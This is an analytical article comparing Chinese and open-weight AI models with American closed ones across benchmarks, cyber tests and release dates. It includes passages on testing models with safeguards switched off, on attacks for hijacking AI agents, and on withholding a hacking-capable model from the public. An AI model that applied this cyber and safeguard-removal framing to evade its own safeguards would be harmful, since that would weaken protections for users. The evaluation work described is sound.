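CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and it openly took the American side in its first publication on DeepSeek. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and announced the results under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, but CAISI didn't convert the difference into months.

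That December, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but still below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks that require a model to work as an agent. GPT-5 had come out three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lag on those tasks was at least three months. In mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on SMT 2025 to GPT-5's 92%, but 84% on OTIS-AIME 2025 to GPT-5's 92%.

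Some of CAISI's later findings are more favorable to Chinese models, which suggests that it isn't shading its results to suit the Commerce Department. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. In July it found that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known attack it tried for hijacking an AI agent. CAISI's agreement with the ECI is stronger evidence, because Epoch AI doesn't answer to the department and uses largely different tests.

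PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, so nobody else can confirm that DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 44% on it. This is a weakness, although keeping the tasks secret also stops developers from training on them. But PortBench is the smallest of the three big contributors to the gap, and without it the 20-point difference in the simple average shrinks to about 17. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks, another of the three, come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of CAISI and shows them only to a few outside parties. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on a hacking platform at Arizona State University, and CAISI's July report lists the benchmark as public.

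CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of the 285 hacking challenges and used the IRT fit to estimate its full cyber score of 32%. The method is sound, because once other models' results have fixed the difficulty of each challenge, a model's success on some of them predicts its chances on the rest. It works badly if the model is unusually good or bad at the kind of challenge that was left out, and this is the test with the widest gap. But only a large error would matter much. Even if DeepSeek V4 Pro's true score were 46%, level with Opus 4.6, the difference in the simple average would still be 17 points.

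For the July capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without their system-level safeguards, such as the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't get these versions. GLM-5.2 has no such safeguards to remove when users run it on their own machines. All the models kept any caution trained into them.

Switching the safeguards off is right for comparing what each country's developers can build, since a refusal would otherwise count as inability. But it probably overstates the gap in the cyber capabilities a criminal can get hold of. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI ran to test safeguards. Switching safeguards off should make little difference to the scores in mathematics or science, where models have few reasons to refuse.

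**Running the models.** A poor setup can make a good model score badly. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on rented servers, using the developers' recommended settings and the maximum amount of thinking. For GLM-5.2, it also used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reproduced the developers' published results on GPQA Diamond for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and on AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2.

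Those checks are good evidence that the models were working properly, but they cover only question-and-answer tests. Much of the gap comes from tasks where a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps. There CAISI gave every model the same basic agent program and the same budget, counted in weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text):

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

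Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If an agent writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million unique ones and rereads until its total input reaches 20 million, its usage is counted as 300,000 for output, 230,000 for unique input and 400,000 for total input, or 930,000 in all. The limit was a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-bench Verified.

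Testing all models the same way makes the comparison controlled, but it doesn't guarantee that each model performs at its best. A developer may have trained its model for a different agent program, or the model may need more tokens to reach the same answer. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent program and budget. It doesn't say whether these conditions lower Chinese models' scores more than American models'. Rerunning CTF-Archive-Diamond with each developer's preferred setup and a larger budget would help show whether they do.

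## How the choice of tests changes the lag

Two of the three tests behind CAISI's eight-month estimate, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that developers can't download. If Chinese models generally do worse on such tests, the mix of public and private tests in an index could change the estimated lag by months. *How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is the most direct attempt to find out. It compared open and closed models on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, and found the lags quoted earlier, 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Counting only Chinese open models gave nearly the same results back to July 2024.

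### A clock for every threshold

The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, they measure the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those was 4.3 months.

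An open model can match a closed one that scores slightly higher. For example, a score of 60% matches 64% because both are at least 60% and below 65%.

The method usually gives a longer lag than the release-day figures in earlier sections. In the invented example from the beginning, C1 had 44 points, so C2, with 60, was the first Chinese model to reach 45, 50, 55 and 60. A1 had crossed 45 and 50 nine months before C2 came out, and A2 had crossed 55 and 60 five months before. The researchers count each pair of models once per benchmark, so C2 adds one gap of nine months and one of five, which average seven. The ordinary lag was about nine months on the day before C2's release and five on the day itself. The study's figures are therefore best compared with the lag on an average day, which on the ECI was 6.0 months for Chinese models in 2026, not with the 4.9 months on release days.

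This confused at least one commenter, who objected that a data point put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, although Grok 4, which had scored higher, was only a little over six months old at the time. One of the researchers agreed that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier. But the method measures how long a gap was open before it closed, and Kimi K2.5 had closed one that had been open for about ten months.

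The current estimate leaves out any gap that open models haven't yet closed. If open models are stuck at 30% on a benchmark, that benchmark adds nothing to the estimate until one of them scores higher, even if closed models did so long ago. The researchers chose this rule so that today's figure can be compared fairly with older ones, but it can also leave the subjects in which open models are doing worst out of the average.

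The study has about 110 data points going back to 2023, or six or seven per benchmark. The public and private groups each get one or two a month on average, and a strong open release supplies several at once, so the current figure for private tests probably depends on a handful of recent models.

More results wouldn't necessarily help, because the scores have to come from the same setup. The commenter suggested adding the 46% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. The researcher was reluctant because CAISI runs the test differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose scores the study uses. They agreed that an official score of about that size would add a gap of about five months, measured against models from November 2025, and one of eight or nine months, measured against Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

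### Why the private lag is longer

The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train for public tests. They may fail to filter the test questions out of their training data, or they may train on similar tasks. SemiAnalysis describes how easily a company can do the latter by building many training environments that closely mimic a benchmark. Its staff prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though they accept that K3 may score higher on their chosen set of agent tests. This is only limited evidence for the explanation, because they attribute their preference partly to Anthropic's better products.

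The private tests also cover different subjects. Here are the 17 benchmarks, grouped by what they mainly test:

| Subject | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4 | GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
| Exam knowledge | none | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Coding and agent work | WeirdML, METR time horizons | Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench |
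| Puzzles and abstract reasoning | SimpleBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | none |
| Long texts | FictionLiveBench | none |

The two columns overlap only in mathematics and coding, and even there the kinds of tests differ. The public mathematics tests range from school word problems to competition problems, while the private ones go up to research level. If Chinese models are better at exam questions than at puzzles or research mathematics, the lag on private tests will be longer even if no developer has trained for a test.

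A result from June supports this explanation. AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in the Artificial Analysis index, is private, so developers have never seen its 91 tasks. Towards AI's *TAI #210* reports that GLM-5.2 came third on it, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 came out 19 days before GLM-5.2. Unless an older American model is missing from that ranking, the lag on this test was less than three weeks, so keeping a test secret doesn't by itself produce a long lag.

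Several measurement problems also lengthen the lag on private benchmarks. Testers have to run these benchmarks themselves, and may not test every Chinese model. According to the commenter, METR's latest Chinese result was for a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025, which it found roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If nobody tests the first Chinese model that could have crossed a threshold, the measured lag keeps growing until someone tests a later one. The researchers excluded data points where they thought this made a big difference. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each case first, and the researchers overruled it only to restore points.

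Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones. The first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck, and the group with more models tested has more chances of a lucky score.

When testers run a Chinese model privately, they often use an outside hosting company that promises not to keep the questions. Bugs sometimes cause these hosts to serve a slightly worse version of the model, which can be hard to notice. Some closed developers may also have seen "private" questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its questions to closed developers' own services to test their models.

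Four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on scores that developers or other outsiders submitted, using varying settings. For Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers added five open models' scores by hand from public or self-reported sources, and every crossing by an open model on that test comes from those five. Companies naturally report scores from favourable settings, which could make open models seem to catch up sooner.

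All of these would make the two figures differ even if nobody trained for public tests. Such training probably explains part of the difference, but the study can't show how much. A fairer experiment would split one benchmark at random, publish half the tasks, keep the other half secret and compare the lags a year later.

The researchers suspect that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores. They call this speculation. Results on AA-Briefcase, which imitates real office work fairly closely, are some evidence against it.

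In the study, the lag on both groups of tests was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. SemiAnalysis finds instead that the lag is shrinking. It uses a new set of tests for each era of AI and measures how long open models take to match the era's first leading closed model. They took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, where Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each era.

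Part of this drop comes from using Opus 4.5 as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same four tests, and open models needed six months to pass it, so measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third. The choice of tests also matters, because they cover coding, web research and office-style tasks but not research mathematics or abstract puzzles. Chinese developers could well be catching up on the subjects these tests cover while falling further behind on the ones in the private column.

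### Cyber

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the lag in a single subject. The institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts at each of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering. A technically minded non-specialist could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. The institute also ran each model ten times on the simulated company network described in the previous section.

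| Model | Separate tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex: 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5: just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5: more than 7 months |

The institute's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the network implies a longer lag, because Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and wasn't the best American model at cyber tasks even when it was released.

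GLM-5.2's lag is almost three months longer on the network than on the separate tasks, although both measure cyber ability. On the network, a model has to keep to a plan for a very long time. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of the plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

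Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests, so the lag in cyber seems to have shrunk. The institute warned against assuming that trend will continue, because GLM-5.2 matched American models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models brought some of the largest jumps the institute had measured.

Three months later the lag seemed to have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI has a version of its index for cyber alone, built from about 15 benchmarks according to jc-aiwiki (2026). On 16 October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used it to place Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

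| Model | Released or announced | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| **GLM-5.3** | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | later in 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores above GPT-5.4 and below Mythos Preview, the first American model to beat it. Counting back from 16 October gives 7.4 months to GPT-5.4 and 6.3 to Mythos Preview, which matches the published 6 to 7. But the British institute counted from the open model's release, and by that method GLM-5.3, released in mid-August, was about 4.3 to 5.4 months behind. The two results are closer than they look, and they are not evidence that the lag grew between July and October. Some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests, so an error of a month or more wouldn't be surprising.

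GLM-5.3 also shows how relying on a single benchmark can change the estimated lag. On CyberGym, a public test of finding security flaws, it scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). On that test alone, China had no lag. Z.ai also reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 in July. These scores suggest a lag of a little over four months at release, if the two sets of results are comparable. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did less well than Western ones on other security and coding tests, so a headline about CyberGym, though accurate, described its most flattering result.

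Another estimate, from a study of cyber tasks timed by human professionals, put Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 model 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai, which relays a summary by the newsletter writer Jack Clark. The tasks came from seven existing benchmarks, including CyberGym, and from a new set of 291 tasks whose times ten security professionals helped estimate. Apart from the results on CyberGym alone, the cyber results for the best open models of 2026 mostly show a lag of four to seven months.

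### Furniture photos and research mathematics

Epoch AI's furniture test is very different from a cyber benchmark. It uses 60 photos, taken during three builds, of IKEA furniture deliberately assembled wrongly. The model gets the instructions and has to find the mistake. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) explains that the model must work out a three-dimensional shape from a flat picture and compare it with the correct assembly. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra set the record. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind, and DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* names Kimi K3 as the Chinese model concerned.

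The seven-month lag is a rough estimate. A model that gets half of 60 photos right has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The best score rose by about 5 points a month, so chance could move the lag by more than two months in either direction. Kimi K3 had also been out for ten weeks when Epoch AI published the result. If the seven months are counted up to September, the lag on the model's release day was closer to five months.

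FrontierMath gives a long lag too. It has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 much harder ones in Tier 4, and only 12 of the 350 are public, according to Our World in Data. Models can write and run Python code as they work, and get a point only for a correct final answer. Aigazine reports that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on the first three tiers, and further behind on harder problems. That comparison included GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Qwen and Kimi models, so it probably dates from early 2026.

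The lag on FrontierMath hadn't shortened by July 2026. Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out on 11 December 2025, so Kimi K3 was more than seven months behind on the day Moonshot announced it. OpenAI's access to the problems could have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, but nobody has shown that it did.

On competition mathematics, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro within three points of GPT-5.5, with both close to full marks. Writers could therefore cite genuine results to claim either that China has caught up in mathematics or that it is more than half a year behind. FrontierMath is more informative than the competition tests.

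### The 35 tests that Moonshot chose

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 sorted them into 12 tests of agent work, 12 of vision, eight of coding and three of reasoning and knowledge. Kimi K3's record against the three leading American models was:

| Rival | Age on 16 July | Tests on which Kimi K3 scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 (86%) |
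| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 (54%) |

If winning most of the tests counts as being better, Kimi K3 was better than Opus 4.8 and a week-old OpenAI model. Only the third rival, Fable 5, was better than Kimi K3, which would put China 37 days (1.2 months) behind. The Artificial Analysis index also matched Kimi K3 with Fable 5, which gives the same lag.

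But vision and agent work make up 24 of the 35 tests. scaling01 found no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long texts. No test measures how many tokens a model needs to reach an answer, and the American models generally need fewer. Mathematics appears only in MathVision, which uses pictures, and in parts of two general exams, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Moonshot classed those two exams as reasoning tests, though scaling01 considers them mostly tests of knowledge. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 aren't on the list.

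The omissions matter because they include subjects in which outside testers found Chinese models several months behind. They don't prove that Moonshot hid bad results. Many developers publish mostly coding and agent tests because customers pay for those abilities, and a company that wanted only to look good wouldn't have published 23 tests on which its own model didn't beat Fable 5. Still, choosing which tests to publish can distort a comparison even when every score is real. If two models are equally good and each wins 35 of 70 tests, either developer could publish only the 35 that its own model won.

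Counting wins also leaves out their size, so a lead of half a point on a nearly solved test cancels out a deficit of 30 points on a hard one. And tests can cover a subject without representing it well. Moonshot published 12 vision tests, yet Epoch AI's test with furniture photos suggests that Kimi K3 was months behind on at least one kind of visual reasoning.

scaling01 accepts that Kimi K3's coding was comparable to that of the leading American models. It also did very well in two places outside Moonshot's own announcement. It came first on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, ahead of Fable 5. On KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast low-level code for AI chips, it shared the lead with Fable 5.

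### One model, many lags

Kimi K3 has been through enough tests to show the whole spread for a single model. These are its lags in mid-July, shortest first:

| Test or index | Lag |
|---|---|
| Building web pages (WebDev Arena) | none |
| Fast code for AI chips (KernelBench) | 1.2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Cyber (British and American institutes) | roughly 3 to 5.5 months |
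| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Furniture photos | about 5 to 7 months |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath) | more than 7 months |

Every row has the same date and model, yet the lags differ by more than seven months. That spread is wider than the stated uncertainty of any single estimate in earlier sections, except those for models that hardly anyone had tested.

An overall lag has to combine rows like these, and the data don't determine how much each should count. For example, three of the rows show lags of zero for web pages, four months for cyber and seven months for mathematics. Equal weights give an average of 3.7 months. Giving web pages 60% of the weight and the others 20% each lowers the average to 2.2 months, while giving mathematics the 60% raises it to 5.0. Real indices average scores before looking up a date, but their weights shift the lag in the same direction.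 Epoch AI's statistical fit has the same problem, because a subject with more benchmarks has more influence on the result.

The overall lag also doesn't have to fall in the middle of the published lags for single subjects. Epoch AI put open models four months behind overall in the first part of 2026, which is less than its own figures for cyber and furniture. Some of the difference comes from timing, since Epoch published the cyber and furniture figures in the autumn, weeks after the Chinese models had come out. Some comes from the fact that no single American model leads in every subject, which can make the lags on single subjects longer than the overall lag, as with Dborin's 18 separate measures.

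Estimates of the lag in a single subject also tend to come from people who chose the subject because it worried or interested them. Nobody has published a careful estimate for, say, translation or customer service, where the lag might be very short. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December is sound for the mix of work that Artificial Analysis tests. But a bank preparing for AI-assisted attacks would do better to start from the estimate of four to seven months for cyber, and a mathematics department from the FrontierMath results, even though those results are older and cover fewer models.

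## Comparing open Chinese models with closed American ones

The LessWrong study, Epoch AI's cyber and furniture estimates, and Raschka's 93-day estimate all compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever country the models come from. People often read these lags as Chinese lags because the two comparisons overlap so much. Epoch AI notes that its US–China gap closely resembles the gap between open and closed models.

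Usually the substitution does little harm, but at times the two lags have been months apart, and once more than a year.

### Where the two comparisons part

Adding models to a group can raise its frontier but never lower it. On a given index and date, open Chinese models therefore trail closed American ones by at least as many months as Chinese models as a whole do, and by at least as many months as open models from all countries do.

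The lag of open models and the lag of Chinese models differed most in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open American model. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later. Open models therefore had no lag during those weeks, while the best Chinese models were roughly level with GPT-4, which was 16 months old. *How far behind are open models?* shows that before Llama 3.1, the lag was also notably longer for Chinese models than for open models in general.

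Open American models then lost their lead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the change to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model on Arena, and finds that Chinese models stayed ahead through January 2026. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on the ECI, five points below an open Alibaba model released eleven days earlier. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

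Since then, closed Chinese models have caused most of the differences. In Stanford's Arena data for March 2026, the American leader was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, and 49 points ahead of the best open-weight model. The second gap is larger, so ByteDance's model can't have been open. The Arena frontier had been gaining 7.5 points a month. At that rate, China was 5.2 months behind and open models were 6.5 months behind.

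According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba offers several of its strongest models only through its own service. One of them, Qwen3-Max, made almost no difference to the lag because it scored 145.28 on the ECI, compared with 145.26 for Alibaba's best open model. Another, Qwen 3.6 Plus, cut China's lag to 4.4 months on 31 March 2026, when open Chinese models were still 7.8 months behind. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.1 closed most of that difference a week later, on 7 April.

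The newest case is Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on 16 November without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports scores from Alibaba's own charts. The model scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, just above Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2), but its 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was well below both Opus 5.5 (59.6) and Kimi K3.1 (67.2). These results don't show which Chinese model is best overall. But Raschka's three-month estimate for December covers only open-weight models, so it would leave out Qwen4-Max even if that model were ahead. On his scale, three months is therefore an upper limit on China's lag.

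### Four months or seven

In October 2025, Epoch AI published its first ECI-based estimate of how far open models lag closed ones. It plotted both frontiers over time and averaged the horizontal distance between them across the scores that both covered. An open model counted as caught up if its score wasn't significantly lower than the closed model's. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI gives as three in its summary. The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

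At that point the data were missing some important open models. The best open model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, at 139.6, more than ten points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the data probably overstated the current gap, and suggested that gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 would turn out better than R1. In later data, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below R1. The important omission was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released in July 2025, which later scored 145.8. Including it would have cut the gap to GPT-5 by more than half.

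The "four months" that people now quote comes from the second ECI estimate, from May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model available and the last time the closed frontier was no better than that model, allowing for error. On average, the open models trailed by four months and 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11 points).

Epoch AI calls this four-month gap slightly larger than the October gap, but the difference is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is well inside October's interval, and the first method gives every score equal weight while the second gives every day equal weight.

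A bigger puzzle is that the May estimate gives a lag of four months for an 8-point gap. As noted earlier, 8 points should take 6.9 months at the usual 14 points a year. Unusually fast progress doesn't explain the difference, because the frontier rose about 13 points a year between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35, April 2026).

The allowance for error explains much more. Epoch AI based it on bootstrap resamples, like the intervals described earlier. If the open model beat a closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. An open model can pass this test even if it is probably the weaker model. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

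For example, on 28 May, the last day of the period, the best open model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60, 7.75 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released 6.3 months earlier, with 153.45. Dividing the 7.75 points by the yearly rate gives 6.6 months, so the two methods nearly agree. The lag falls below four months only if the allowance is large enough for Kimi K2.6 to count as matching GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more. The lag then runs from the next record-setting model, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and is 3.7 months.

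The allowance accounts for about two of the three missing months. Rounding could account for much of the rest, since Epoch AI gives all these figures as whole numbers.

A 5% rule can make a lag look shorter when there is little test data for a model. The model's score then varies more between resamples, so it can more easily count as level with a better model. The closed Qwen3-Max is an extreme example. It scored 144.9 in the May data, but its 90% interval reached 159.4, about the score of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI compares models within the same resample, which removes the uncertainty they share but not the uncertainty from limited testing of one model.

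Epoch AI's estimate for China uses a different allowance, a flat one point. From January to May 2026 the best open models were all Chinese: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's headline figures, seven months for China since 2023 and four months for open models in 2026, therefore do not mean that open models are well ahead of Chinese ones. By the one-point rule, China's lag over that January to May period averaged about 6.2 months (the author's calculation from the September scores), close to the six months that Epoch AI gets for open models under its strict rule.

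### How "four months" became a claim about China

The July 2026 edition of Mozilla's report on open models put the gap between open and closed models at 3.3%, based on Arena data from March, according to IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026). The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead gave the lag in months, putting it at about 4.4, and also cited Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

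Mozilla got its figure by fitting trends to METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate. In its fit, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74.

Mozilla calls the computation a simplified reproduction, and METR had little data on Chinese models, at least in the spring. METR's latest Chinese result at that point, for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2, roughly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. That gap is almost twice the lag Mozilla estimated. METR may have tested stronger Chinese models before September, but a line fitted through a few points is weak support for an estimate given to a decimal place.

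Mozilla's estimate isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's either, because Epoch AI uses METR's time horizons as one of the inputs to its index.

The day after the September edition came out, the technology site Tom's Hardware ran *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article correctly describes the 4.4 months as a gap between open and closed models. It also notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer had called the report partly advocacy. A French site's headline, *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*, went further and gave the 4.4 months as the lag of Chinese open models behind American closed ones. Europa Press covered the same report in *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026), a headline that compares open and closed models without mentioning China.

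These headlines replace "open" with "Chinese", but that is their smallest problem, since the best open model in September was Chinese. The word "now" is a bigger problem because Epoch AI's four-month estimate ran only to May and depended on the generous 5% rule. China was 5.9 months behind on 1 September by Epoch AI's one-point rule.

### What release dates hide

All these lags run from one public date to another. Developers finish a model before they release it, and some models never reach the public at all. If American developers hold a finished model for h_US months and Chinese developers for h_CN months, then

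lag in building = lag in releases + h_US − h_CN.

If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel and the published lag is right.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of an American company delaying a model's release. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but limited access to partners working on cyber defence because of the model's hacking ability.

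The public got something similar on 9 June, when Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. *Behold Mythos!* explains that they are identical, except that Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or using its answers to copy the model, and gives worse help with building advanced AI.

An analyst can therefore choose from three American dates for roughly the same level of capability. The Chinese side has two dates, because Moonshot usually opens its own service first and publishes the weights later. Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot opened the Kimi K3 service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot opened the Kimi K3.1 Pro service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

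Suppose that Kimi K3.1 Pro turns out to be exactly as capable as Mythos Preview. Its lag in months would then be:

| American date | To Moonshot's service | To the open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of Mythos Preview (24 February) | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview (7 April) | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Public release of Fable 5 (9 June) | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The longest lag is almost twice the shortest, even with no disagreement about how good either model is. Which lag is right depends on the question. A customer choosing what to buy would count the lag from June, while an official asking what American companies can build would count it from February. The official would also need to date the Chinese model from the day Moonshot's staff first used it, and that date isn't public.

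Including restricted American models barely changes the estimated lag of a weaker Chinese model. For Kimi K3, counting from the internal use of Mythos Preview adds only nine days.

Including restricted models widens the gap in points. The author's calculation from Epoch AI's May scores gives an average open–closed gap of 8.1 points for January to May, in line with the published 8. Adding Mythos Preview from 7 April, at scaling01's rough estimate of 161, raises the average to about 8.8 points. The time lag stays the same because released American models had already passed the best open model's level. The estimate of 161 is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses the company's own version of the ECI, whose scores may not match the public ones.

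Other American systems aren't in the comparison. Epoch AI's May data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no ECI score. Epoch AI acknowledges that closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimate of the lag may be too short as a result.

It is much harder to find out whether Chinese developers do the same. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, five days before the launch, and Moonshot published its weights about twelve days after opening its service. These rollout dates don't show how long each company had been running its model internally, and no Chinese developer seems to have published a date comparable to Anthropic's 24 February.

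The American delay is probably longer, at least for the strongest models. A developer that is behind has more to gain from a quick release, because its model loses much of its appeal once a rival's next one comes out. Mythos Preview was also restricted because of a level of hacking ability that no Chinese model had shown by then. If American developers always waited six weeks to release a model and Chinese ones waited zero to six weeks, the lag in building would be up to 1.4 months longer than the lag in releases. But the six weeks come from one unusual model, so 1.4 months is only an illustration.

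The balance could change. According to Stan, Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological and nuclear risks. When a Chinese model scores low on hacking tests, its developer's intent may soon be part of the reason, as is already the case with Fable 5.

### How testers run the models

Only OpenAI or its partners can run GPT-5.5, but anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3. This adds a source of error to tests of open models, because the tester may be using a copy that somebody else set up.

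Testers often run private benchmarks through outside hosts to keep the questions secret. METR, Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) and the maker of WeirdML all do this, according to *How far behind are open models?*. Epoch AI's data show runs through two hosting companies, Fireworks (for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and Together (for GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking).

A faulty host makes the lag look longer, though comparing several hosts can catch large faults. Outside hosts can't explain every poor result. Artificial Analysis first scored Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights were released, so that score must have come from Moonshot's own service. CAISI avoided outside hosts by running the weights itself on rented servers.

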